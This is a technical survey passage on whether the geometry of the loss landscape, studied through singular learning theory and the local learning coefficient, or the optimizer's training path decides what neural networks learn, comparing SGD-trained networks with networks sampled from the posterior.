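# Tests of whether the loss landscape or the training path decides what a neural network learns

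## What it means for the landscape or the path to decide the outcome

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training searches for good values of the weights by running the network on examples, measuring its errors as a single number, the loss, and adjusting the weights to reduce it. A large network has far more weights than the examples can determine, so many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well. Even a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions (recounted in Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). Settings that agree on the training examples can disagree widely on other inputs. The question is what determines which of these settings training reaches.

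One answer is that the geometry of the landscape decides the outcome. Some solutions have many neighbouring settings of the weights that fit almost as well, and others have few. If the chance that training reaches a solution is proportional to the number of these neighbours, then the result can be predicted from the loss function without knowing the path training took. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory makes this idea mathematically precise for Bayesian learning, in which the learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights.

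The other answer is that the training path decides what the network learns. Practitioners start from one random setting of the weights and take small steps, rather than keeping a probability for every setting. Where the steps lead may depend on the rule for stepping and on which data came first. Both answers could be partly right, and much of the evidence cited for either one also fits the other.

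### The landscape and the posterior

The loss landscape is the surface that the training loss forms over the space of weights when the architecture and data are fixed. For a network with weights w and n training examples, the training loss L_n(w) is the average negative log probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses, both have this form.

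A Bayesian learner begins with a prior φ(w), which encodes how plausible each setting is before any data arrive, and reweights it by fit. The result is the posterior:

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n L_n(w))

A tempered posterior has one more number in it, the inverse temperature β:

p_β(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−β n L_n(w))

At β = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. At β = 0 the data have no effect and it equals the prior. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best-fitting weights. Neither formula contains a starting point, a step size or an order of presentation, so shuffling the examples leaves L_n and the posterior unchanged.

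### What an optimizer does, and what a sampler does

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training algorithm, picks a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient g of the loss on that batch, and moves the weights a short way downhill:

w ← w − η g

Here η is the learning rate. Many other optimizers multiply the gradient by a matrix P, called a preconditioner, before each step. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) describes AdamW as using a diagonal P, which rescales each weight separately, and Shampoo as using a non-diagonal P, which accounts for how weights interact. Adam, on which AdamW is based, keeps running averages of the gradient, m, and of its square, v. It moves each weight by η m / √v (with a small constant added to the denominator), so weights with consistently small gradients move about as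 far as the others. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. It takes the running average of the gradient matrix, whose singular value decomposition is U Σ Vᵀ, and steps along an approximation to U Vᵀ, which makes the step equally long in every direction in the matrix.

None of these rules contains an instruction to visit weights in proportion to their posterior probability. A posterior sampler does. The standard example is the Langevin equation,

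dw = −∇U(w) dt + √2 dB, with U = β n L_n − log φ

in which B is Brownian motion, random jitter of the same strength everywhere and in every direction. Left to run long enough, it visits each region with exactly the frequency that the tempered posterior assigns to it. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is the version that scales to large networks: it uses small-batch gradients and adds fresh Gaussian noise at each step. In the form that Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, write down, the gradient term carries a factor ε/2 and the noise has variance ε. Because one number controls both, a change of step size does not, for small steps, change the distribution that the sampler settles into.

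SGD also has noise, but it comes from the choice of batch and isn't added deliberately. Its strength therefore depends on the learning rate and the batch size, and its shape depends on where the weights are in the landscape. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) states that a discretised Langevin equation without its correction step is the same as plain SGD, except that the Langevin noise is independent and identically distributed. A good part of the dispute depends on this difference.

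### Room around a solution: the local learning coefficient

To measure room, take a solution w* at a local minimum and a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks with it, and the rate is what matters. In the definition of Lau and colleagues,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), m is a whole number, the multiplicity, and c is a constant. A lower λ means a more degenerate solution, one with more room.

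For a single weight w with loss L = w², the loss stays below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If L = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the intervals measure 0.02 for w² and 0.2 for w⁴. At a tolerance of 0.00000001, they measure 0.0002 and 0.02, so the interval for the flatter function, w⁴, has gone from 10 times as long as the other to 100 times as long. Multiplying the loss by a constant makes it steeper but changes only c, not λ, so the interval for 100w² is a tenth as long as that for w² at every tolerance.

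With d weights and an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ = d/2. Each direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss lowers λ by 1/2, so a sum of eight squares in a space of ten weights has λ = 4. Where sets of solutions cross, logarithms and more unusual values of λ appear. For example, Levine considers a²b², which is zero on two crossing lines, and finds λ = 1/2 with m = 2. For a real network, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling around the trained weights, which introduces errors.

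### The free-energy formula

The LLC matters because it enters the posterior mass of a region. Take a region A of weight space with best point w_A. Its free energy F_n(A) is the negative log of the integral of φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) over A, so that lower free energy means more posterior mass, and a gap of ΔF between two regions means odds of exp(ΔF) in favour of the lower one. Watanabe's expansion for large n, which Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, apply region by region, is

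F_n(A) = n L_n(w_A) + λ_A log n − (m_A − 1) log log n + O_p(1)

The first term penalizes poor fit, and the second penalizes solutions that occupy little parameter volume. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives an exact version of this split, in which free energy equals the expected total loss under the posterior plus the divergence of the posterior from the prior. When two solutions have equal loss, the first term cancels, and λ determines which one gets more posterior mass once n is large enough. *Patterning* (2026) builds on this case, where different algorithms fit equally well.

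The last term, O_p(1), stands for everything that stays bounded as n grows, including the prior volume of the region. The formula does not specify this term's value. The term does not matter in the limit of infinite n, but it may matter at the n of an actual experiment. At n = 1,000, a difference of 1 in λ multiplies the odds by 1,000, and a difference of 6.9 in the constant terms in the opposite direction cancels that effect.

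Chen and colleagues study a network that passes six inputs through two hidden dimensions and whose solutions form regular polygons. The pentagon has loss 0.06874 and λ = 7, and the hexagon has loss 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. The pentagon should hold more of the posterior when there are few samples, and the hexagon should hold more when there are many. If those losses are taken at face value, the two leading terms balance near n = 445 samples. Chen and colleagues calculate from the formula that the switch happens at about 600, and their posterior samples showed it between 600 and 700. A constant term of just under 3 would move the crossing from 445 to 600.

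Tempering multiplies the loss term by β and, to leading order, leaves λ log n unchanged, so a smaller β shifts probability mass towards solutions with lower λ and higher loss. Which of two solutions has the lower free energy therefore depends on both n and β, and researchers who report a reversal have to state what they held fixed.

### Landscape-determined and trajectory-determined

Let Y be some outcome of training: the accuracy on a test set, say, or which of two algorithms the network implements. Y is landscape-determined if

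P(Y | L_n, φ, n, β, optimizer, history) = P(Y | L_n, φ, n, β)

An outcome Y is landscape-determined if, for a fixed loss, prior, number of samples and inverse temperature, its distribution does not change with the optimizer, the optimizer's settings or the history of training. If the distribution does change with any of these, Y is trajectory-determined.

The definition concerns distributions, so only a difference in frequencies over many runs counts as evidence. Two runs with different random seeds may well end in different places on either view, since the posterior is spread over many solutions. The definition is also relative to Y, so the landscape could determine a network's test accuracy but not its internal algorithm.

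Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, is easy to count as a Gaussian prior. The learning rate and batch size are harder to classify, because they set the strength of SGD's noise and so may act through β. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimated LLCs, even though most training losses fell to zero. This finding alone does not show whether SGD departed from the landscape's ranking or followed a tempered ranking at a smaller β.

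Initialization is the hardest factor to classify as landscape or path. In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Filan pointed out that people often treat the distribution of starting weights as the prior. The prior enters the formula only through the constant term, but the variance of the starting weights can change what sort of learning takes place. Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and one of the theory's main proponents, answered that in the polygon network the constant is not negligible at the sample sizes of the experiments, and guessed that it might absorb the effect. He may be right, but if experimenters can count the starting point as part of the prior after seeing the result, no result can show that it mattered as part of the path. They have to decide how to classify it before they see the result.

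The definition also does not mention λ. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay sympathetic to the research programme, argues that the singular expansion may fail at realistic sample sizes even for a perfect Bayesian learner. The expansion holds the number of weights fixed while the sample size n goes to infinity, but real networks have enormous numbers of weights. It also requires exact degeneracy. One of the essay's examples is the factorization of a matrix whose singular values decay as a power law without reaching zero. The singular approximation requires setting the small values to zero, which gives the wrong growth of free energy with n. If the essay is right, an experiment in which λ fails to predict the trained network could mean either that training did not follow the posterior or that it did but λ did not describe the posterior.

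### Five claims about training

"Training is Bayesian" can mean several things, and a result that refutes one of them may leave the next untouched. In order of decreasing strength:

1. *Exact posterior.* Training ends at weights w with the probability that the posterior assigns to them, at β = 1.
2. *Tempered posterior.* The same holds for some other β, which the optimizer's settings fix.
3. *Reachable regions.* Training follows a tempered posterior inside the regions it can reach, but which regions it reaches may depend on the path.
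4. *Effective landscape.* Inside those regions training follows a tempered posterior for a modified loss, the original plus a term specific to the optimizer.
5. *No landscape.* No such term exists.

Each of the first four claims follows from the one above it, and the last is the negation of the effective-landscape claim. Outcomes are landscape-determined without qualification only under the exact and tempered claims. Under the effective-landscape claim, despite its name, outcomes are trajectory-determined in the sense above, because the extra term changes when the optimizer does. People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about this label, but they would only be disagreeing about words.

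The exact-posterior claim rules out the most. If it holds, the learning rate, the batch size, the choice between SGD and Adam and the order of the data don't affect how often each outcome occurs, and the odds between any two regions equal exp(ΔF). Few people would expect the claim to hold literally. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that it would require the gradient noise to be the same everywhere in weight space and equal in all directions, and the temperature to be 1.

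The tempered-posterior claim drops only the requirement on the temperature. With β free, an experiment with just two possible outcomes can hardly refute the claim, because adjusting β can match a wide range of odds. Three or more outcomes make a stricter test, because a single β must match all the frequencies. The claim also still requires that two optimizers with the same β agree and that history make no difference. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives a counterexample in a model simple enough to solve. In that model, SGD settles onto a one-dimensional set of weights, while the Bayesian distribution has positive density everywhere, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is infinite for every β. This matters less for the network's outputs, because the divergence compares distributions over weights, and many different weights can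 compute the same function.

The reachable-regions claim predicts what training does within a region, but not which region it reaches. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) defends a version in which SGD's local steady state is a tempered posterior with a correction for how accessible each region is. Under the claim, two runs can end in different places because they started in different places, but two runs in the same region at the same β must have the same distribution there. To test this, researchers must define the regions before looking at the results, because otherwise they could attribute any discrepancy to a difference of region.

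The effective-landscape claim can also be made trivially true. Any positive density p(w) equals exp(−U(w)) for U = −log p(w), so there is always a modified loss that reproduces an optimizer's long-run behaviour if one may construct it from that behaviour. The claim is informative only if the term added to the loss is derived from the update rule in advance and then predicts runs that weren't used to construct it. In that form, the claim would be false if two runs in the same region, with the same optimizer and settings, kept different distributions because of what happened earlier in training.

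The no-landscape claim is only that no term of this kind succeeds. One success would refute it for the optimizer in question. Failures to find such a term can make the claim more plausible but cannot prove it.

### The dispute

Proponents of singular learning theory have not claimed to prove that SGD behaves like the posterior. In 2020, *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* listed "SGD vs the posterior" among its important open problems, and noted that several works had suggested equations for small-batch SGD whose long-run distribution is the posterior. In 2026, Levine still calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry predicts what gradient descent selects. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its relation to SGD is conjectural. *You Are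 What You Eat* (2025) accepts that SGD's weights need not be the most probable ones under the posterior, but says the theory has been a useful guide in practice.

Chen and colleagues give a reason from dynamical systems theory to expect a connection between training and the posterior. The degenerate points of a potential shape the paths of anything that moves on it, and the same points organise the posterior. In their polygon network, SGD lingered at the polygons that also dominated the posterior samples, and the estimated LLC rose as the loss fell. This led them to propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that whenever training jumps from one kind of solution to another, the posterior makes the same jump at some sample size.

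The evidence for this is real but weaker than it may seem. Any method that follows the gradient slows down where the gradient is small, so plateaus at shared critical points are expected under all five claims. The claims differ on the odds between solutions, which plateaus do not reveal. Chen and colleagues write that there is no necessary relation between the two kinds of jump. The posterior's switch from pentagon to hexagon, the clearest in their data, did not appear in their SGD runs. They suggest that high barriers or long distances can keep training from making a switch that occurs freely in the posterior, which is a point in favour of reachable regions over the tempered posterior.

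Murfet makes a similar distinction in his conversation with Filan. If two solutions are close together, and the next step in training can lead to either a simpler solution or a more accurate one, then the solution the posterior favours is a reasonable, testable prediction. If they are far apart, the outcome depends on the whole training path through weight space and is much harder to describe in Bayesian terms. He expects the LLC to be worth measuring in either case, since it describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes a local approach of this kind, treating the neighbourhood of each point along the training path as a small Bayesian model and using it to study the network. This method can work well even if the posterior has no influence on how training reached that point.

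The main objection is that nobody has shown a mechanism. SGD plausibly drifts into broad basins because its noise pushes it out of narrow ones. But the theory's distinctive prediction is that, among equally good solutions, the mass gathers at the most singular points, such as where two lines of solutions cross. SGD's update rule uses the local gradient, which is zero all along both lines and so doesn't push SGD toward the crossing. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, concedes that there is little reason in advance to expect local search to prefer singular solutions, then offers a partial mechanism.

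This is easiest to see in a special case of Larsson's example, the loss x⁴y², which is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, the loss rises like y² on either side of the x-axis, so λ = 1/2 there, and like x⁴ on either side of the y-axis, so λ = 1/4. A Langevin process started on the x-axis with a large β jitters across the axis in a valley whose walls have steepness x⁴. The loss has no gradient along the axis, but the valley gets wider towards the origin, and random jitter carries the process towards the wider part. The average push is −2/x, and its size grows without limit as x approaches zero. The process reaches the origin, passes to the y-axis and stays there, at the lower λ.

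Larsson's general result covers any non-negative loss that is real-analytic (equal to its power series near every point). It suggests that the process moves to ever more singular sets of solutions, as far as it can by moving continuously along the zero set. This restriction again suggests that it matters which regions are reachable. The argument identifies a candidate for the limiting process but doesn't prove convergence to it. It also requires noise of equal strength in all directions, which SGD's noise lacks, and Larsson leaves more realistic kinds of noise as an open question. The objection therefore still holds against SGD as practitioners run it, though it no longer holds, at least heuristically, against Langevin dynamics.

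Pascanu and colleagues argue that the training path can affect the outcome. In a convex problem, which has one basin, the optimizer affects only how fast training reaches the solution. Neural networks are not convex, and Pascanu and colleagues cite work that divides training into a short early stage, in which the weights jump between basins, and a long later stage inside a single basin. A different optimizer can take a different path through the early stage and so reach a qualitatively different solution. They want engineers to use this effect deliberately. Their account contradicts the exact and tempered posterior claims but is compatible with the reachable regions claim, since they say little about how the weights are distributed once they have settled in a basin.

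Different experiments test different claims. The most direct one tests the exact and tempered posterior claims by training many networks, drawing many others from the posterior, and comparing how often each solution appears. Comparing optimizers at matched loss and LLC tests the tempered posterior claim, and also the reachable-regions claim when the networks lie in the same region. Finding hyperparameters that reverse a free-energy ordering would count against the tempered posterior claim if no single β accounts for the reversal. Researchers can also vary the training history while keeping the final data fixed. Any difference between the resulting networks would count against the exact and tempered claims, but it would count against the two claims below them only if the networks differ within one region. To decide between an effective landscape and none, researchers have to derive the extra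 term from an optimizer's update rule and test it on new runs.

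## Comparing trained networks with networks sampled from the posterior

If the landscape decides what training finds, a network drawn at random from all the weights that fit the training data should behave much like a trained one. Researchers test this by drawing many such networks, sampling each region of weight space in proportion to its volume, and comparing their performance on unseen data with that of trained networks. Most of this work tests the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more volume than those that generalize badly.

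The volume hypothesis is a claim about the landscape, and it could be true even if SGD ignored volume. A typical network that fits the training data might score 80% on new examples while SGD reliably finds networks that score 95%, or 65%. Either gap would mean that SGD does not sample by volume. Only a match between trained and sampled networks supports the view that the landscape determines the outcome.

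### Guess and Check

The simplest way to draw fitting networks is Guess and Check, which got its name from Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. It works as follows:

1. Draw every weight at random from a prior, for example uniformly between −1 and 1.
2. Run the network on all the training examples.
3. If it gets any of them wrong, discard the weights and draw again.
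4. If it gets all of them right, keep it.

The procedure uses no gradients, and no draw depends on an earlier one. The networks it keeps are therefore independent, exact samples from the prior restricted to weights with zero training error, which is the posterior when the likelihood is one for networks that make no training errors and zero for all others. The ordinary posterior under cross-entropy loss also gives more weight to networks that are more confident in correct answers. With 16 training examples, a difference of 0.3 in average loss between two networks changes their odds under that posterior by a factor of about 120, even if neither makes a mistake.

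If a fraction p of the prior fits the data, Guess and Check needs 1/p draws on average for each network it keeps. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) uses as a baseline a function that labels examples by coin flips, which fits n two-class examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. At that rate, 16 examples take about 65,000 draws and 32 take 4.3 billion, while random labeling of 30 examples in ten classes would take 10³⁰. Real networks can fit the data more or less often than coin flips would (an untrained network often gives the same answer to every input), but the number of draws still grows so fast that exact sampling has been limited to a few dozen examples in two classes.

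Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, recount an argument from earlier work by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues that explains when randomly guessed weights that fit the training data will generalize. Suppose random weights compute the true function with probability p. A bad function, meaning one that errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs, fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The bad functions that fit all n examples therefore hold, on average, at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the prior probability, while the true function fits every example and keeps its full probability p. The expected share of bad functions among those that fit is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ / p. If p is one in a million and ε is 10%, then 200 examples bring this share below one in a thousand.

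The bound depends on log(1/p) rather than the number of weights, and p can be fairly large for a simple function that many settings of the weights compute. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the volume hypothesis follows from this bias towards simple functions. They also conclude that volume alone explains little, since a prior that favours simple functions helps generalization only when the target is simple.

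### The early comparisons

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) reported the earliest of these experiments in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They estimated two probabilities for the same function f, meaning a complete list of predictions on a test set: the probability that SGD or a variant of it, trained to zero error on a training set, converges on f, and the posterior probability of f given zero training error. The two correlated closely across standard networks and datasets, and the same tiny fraction of functions accounted for most of the probability in both cases. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser", and treated the effects of particular optimizers as second-order.

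Because there are so many possible outcomes, this kind of result is harder to get by chance or by tuning β than a match between two average accuracies. It has two weaknesses. First, the posterior probabilities came from an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide, and Peleg and Hein object that the approximation therefore does not apply to practical networks. Second, when probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, two estimates can differ by a factor of ten on every function and still correlate strongly. A factor of ten between the two most probable functions would be a large effect of the optimizer in practice.

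Chiang and colleagues avoided the approximation by sampling real networks of finite width. Chiang's slides for the work, titled *Loss landscape is all you need*, describe a LeNet, a small convolutional image classifier, with over 10,000 weights. The training sets had 2 to 32 images from two classes of either MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. A network this large can fit its training set perfectly and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so bad solutions certainly existed. Guess and Check nevertheless found networks that did about as well as those trained by SGD and much better than linear models.

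That comparison held within bins of similar training loss. Comparing losses needs care with the ReLU networks used here (each hidden unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise), because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant scales the outputs without changing any classification. Increasing the weights of a network that already fits the data can therefore bring its cross-entropy as close to zero as one likes. Chiang and colleagues removed this freedom by normalizing the weights before computing the loss. They also acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the bins, since most Guess and Check networks have higher losses. The bins make sense for testing whether SGD follows a posterior that rewards low loss, but they cannot support the simpler claim that SGD finds typical zero-error networks, because networks in the low-loss bins are not typical.

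Peleg and Hein traced the reported similarity to two choices in the experiment, one of which was the initialization. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which are large for such a network and produce large outputs. With outputs this large, the loss and gradient are nearly zero as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly, so SGD stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to the training examples. Peleg and Hein used each method to collect 2,000 LeNets that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large initial weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With standard Kaiming initialization, which scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and Check's accuracy did not change, because rescaling a layer does not alter the classifier.

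For the zero-error posterior, this is good evidence of trajectory-determination, because the change of scale moved SGD's accuracy by almost 13 points but did not change the posterior's distribution over classifiers. A posterior built on cross-entropy depends on the scale of the weights, so the result is weaker evidence against it. But Peleg and Hein also stopped well-initialized SGD after one pass through the data, when its normalized losses were comparable to those from Guess and Check. Within the same loss bin, the SGD networks still had higher average accuracy.

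The other choice was the normalization. Chiang and colleagues divided a network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). That product overstates how steeply the output can vary, by an amount that depends on the rank of the weight matrices, and the rank tends to be larger in wider networks. Peleg and Hein divided instead by an estimate of the largest rate at which the output changes with the input. Within a fixed loss bin, Guess and Check improved with width under Chiang's normalization but got worse under theirs. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average accuracy without bins.

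Peleg and Hein found the same pattern in LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, with up to 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10. Widening the network improved SGD but had little effect on Guess and Check or on the probability that a random network fits the data. Adding depth made Guess and Check worse and left SGD unchanged or worse. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. Their explanation for depth is less secure, because two groups of networks can follow the same trend without having the same distribution.

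In another experiment, SGD started from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fitted every training example, yet SGD improved their test accuracy in almost all cases, and the final networks looked no different from those trained from ordinary starting weights. So even among networks with zero training error, SGD moves towards rarer ones that generalize better.

### Counting networks by Wang–Landau sampling

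The Guess and Check experiments used at most 32 training examples. To study larger training sets, Pakman and colleagues used a method from statistical physics. They defined g(A, Q) as the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, and looked for the Q that maximizes g when training accuracy is perfect. A network sampled at random from those with perfect training accuracy would, with high probability, have a test accuracy close to that value.

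They made the weights binary, each either +1 or −1, so that g is a count. Their base network has 75,958 weights and hence 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ settings. A random walk through these settings would almost never see a perfect fit. The Wang–Landau algorithm corrects for this by steering the walk away from common accuracies as it learns how common they are:

1. Set g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), set a factor f to e ≈ 2.718, and start an empty histogram of visits.
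2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (between three and nine here) and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise stay put.
4. Multiply g at the current pair by f and add one visit to the histogram.
5. When all pairs have had similar numbers of visits, clear the histogram, replace f by √f and continue. Stop when f is very close to 1 (here, when log f is at most 2⁻¹⁷).

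Suppose one pair of accuracies has a million networks and another has one. An undirected walk would spend a millionth of its time at the rare pair. If g is correct, step 3 makes the walk spend equal time at both. If g is too low for some pair, the walk goes there too often, and each visit raises g for that pair. An even histogram therefore indicates that the ratios between the counts are about right. The shrinking factor makes later corrections finer.

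The method is slow because every step requires computing the network's accuracy on the full training and test sets. Pakman and colleagues split the range of accuracies into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk for each window on its own graphics processor, and let neighbouring walks exchange networks. The runs with 300 or 600 training examples still took 274 to 645 hours each. To keep them feasible, Pakman and colleagues estimated g only for networks with at most five training errors and test accuracy within a ten-point range around the peak.

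The experiments used three networks and two ten-class datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing in the same format). The comparison networks were trained with the Adam optimizer and BinaryConnect, which adapts gradient training to binary weights, both in small batches (labelled SGD) and on the whole training set at once. The table gives the test accuracy of the typical sampled network, then the accuracy of the SGD-trained network, with the gap in brackets.

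| Dataset and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 55.9 (27.4) | 66.6 / 78.3 (11.7) | 75.0 / 81.7 (6.7) |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 46.2 (16.7) | 70.5 / 77.0 (6.5) | 72.9 / 80.0 (7.1) |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 58.0 (27.1) | 68.7 / 83.6 (14.9) | 77.1 / 87.3 (10.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 56.3 (24.6) | 62.1 / 69.4 (7.3) | 67.3 / 75.7 (8.4) |
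| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 49.9 (17.5) | 61.5 / 67.6 (6.1) | 65.6 / 72.4 (6.8) |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 59.0 (25.6) | 62.0 / 76.9 (14.9) | 68.1 / 79.8 (11.7) |

SGD does better in every cell, but its average advantage over the six rows falls from 23 points at 30 examples to 10 at 300 and 8.5 at 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They also found that the distribution of test accuracy among perfectly fitting networks becomes more sharply peaked as the training set grows, so typical solutions become more alike.

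The gap clearly shrank from 30 to 300 examples. From 300 to 600 it grew in three of the six rows, but by about a point or less, which is well within the variation between SGD runs. We can't tell from these figures whether the gap goes to zero or levels off.

The gap in percentage points also shrinks partly because both methods are approaching 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the ratio of their test errors rises instead. With 30 training examples, the typical sampled base network makes 1.7 times as many test errors as one trained on the whole batch, and with 600 it makes 2.2 times as many. The ratio also rises for the deeper and wider networks on MNIST, but it falls for all three networks on Fashion-MNIST. The evidence that sampled and trained networks are converging is therefore weaker than the gaps alone suggest.

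### The high-entropy advantage

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) also reports that typical networks do better than trained ones. The study used Wang–Landau sampling on a small fully connected network that had to separate points on a spiral. The entropy of a set of networks here is the logarithm of the volume of weight space they occupy. Among networks with very low training loss, the high-entropy ones had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth.

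Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended this to larger problems. Their sampler treats the weights as the positions of particles and the training loss as their energy, simulates their motion, and estimates the density of networks at each combination of training loss and test performance. The published version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports that high-entropy networks generally outperform those that SGD and other conventional methods reach, and that the advantage is larger in narrower networks. Pakman and colleagues note that, in one of the examples, the advantage disappears when the network is wide enough.

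This supports the volume hypothesis as a claim about the landscape, but not the claim that SGD samples from the posterior. If typical solutions outperform the ones SGD finds, then SGD's solutions are atypical. They are also atypical in Peleg and Hein's experiments, but there they outperform the typical ones.

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, by the same four researchers, suggests how that could happen. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it starts to generalize. The paper proposes that gradient-based optimizers "cool" the weights too quickly and trap them in solutions that do not generalize, as when a liquid hardens into glass before it can crystallize. A toy optimizer built on Wang–Landau dynamics removed the delay. On this account, the generalizing solution occupies more volume but training reaches it late, which fits the reachable-regions claim better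 than the tempered-posterior claim.

Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement between Peleg and Hein and Yang and colleagues to sample size, since Peleg and Hein used few examples and Yang and colleagues used many. Their own results don't show this. With 600 MNIST images, the most they tried, SGD was still ahead by 6.7 to 10.2 points, so a reversal at larger sizes would be an extrapolation. Their study also differs from that of Yang and colleagues in other ways that might matter. One used binary weights and the other continuous ones. Pakman and colleagues counted every network with no training errors, while Yang and colleagues looked at networks with low training loss. Chiang and colleagues had found that among perfectly fitting networks, those with lower loss generalize better, so a sampler restricted to low loss may score higher for that reason alone. Running both samplers on the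 same continuous network at several sample sizes would separate these explanations.

### Width and depth in a solvable case

In these experiments, width and depth had no consistent effect on randomly sampled networks. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved how width and depth affect such sampling in matrix factorization, a common theoretical stand-in for neural networks. The learner is given some measurements of an unknown matrix, such as a few of its entries, and must predict the rest. It represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices, W = W_d ⋯ W_2 W_1, with depth d (the number of factors) and width k (the size of the inner dimensions). Guess and Check draws the factors at random and keeps any product that matches the measurements within a small tolerance.

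For a fixed depth, generalization under Guess and Check falls to chance as the width grows. A two-layer linear factorization shows why. With independent factors of mean zero, each entry of the product is a sum of k random terms:

W_ij = (1/√k) · Σ_l a_il b_lj

By the central limit theorem, each entry becomes Gaussian as k grows. Any two different entries have zero covariance, so in the Gaussian limit they are independent, and observing some entries gives no information about the others. The kept matrices agree with the training data, but their other entries are as random as before.

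In one example, every entry of a 2 × 2 matrix is 1 and the lower right one is hidden. If the factorization has width k = 1, every product has rank one, so its rows are multiples of each other and the three visible entries force the hidden one to be 1. If k is very large, the hidden entry of a sampled matrix that fits the visible entries is close to a random draw from a Gaussian with mean zero. Gradient descent avoids this problem if it starts from small weights, because it then tends to build up the matrix one direction at a time and finds low-rank solutions even when the factorization is wide.

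The result reverses as depth grows, and Guess and Check becomes perfect when the true matrix has rank one and the measurements suffice to identify it. A product of random matrices stretches some directions more than others, and the difference tends to grow with each factor. For 2 × 2 matrices with independent standard Gaussian entries, each additional factor halves the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger one, on a geometric average over many factors. After ten factors the ratio is typically around one in a thousand, so the prior puts nearly all its probability on matrices close to rank one. The measurements then narrow these down to the true matrix.

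The depth result depends on how well that prior matches the target. If the true matrix had rank two with comparable singular values, the same depth would bias Guess and Check toward wrong answers. This may be why depth helped in Zhang's spiral problem, hurt in Peleg and Hein's image problems and had mixed effects for Pakman and colleagues. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* also assumes different priors in its two theorems, so they do not show that width hurts and depth helps under a single prior.

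The width theorem does not carry over directly to images either. In the linear factorization, predicting a hidden entry is like predicting the output for an input orthogonal to the training inputs, and in a very wide linear network that output is unrelated to the training outputs. Two images of the digit 7 are far from orthogonal, and even an infinitely wide network gives them correlated outputs. This is consistent with Peleg and Hein's finding that width left Guess and Check's performance roughly unchanged and well above chance. It is less obviously consistent with Pakman and colleagues' finding that wider networks generally did better under random sampling.

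### The volume around a trained network

None of these samplers can handle a language model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead start from a trained network and estimate its local volume, which is the prior probability of the region around it in which the network behaves almost the same. "Almost the same" usually means that the outputs differ from those of the trained network by less than 0.01 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence on average.

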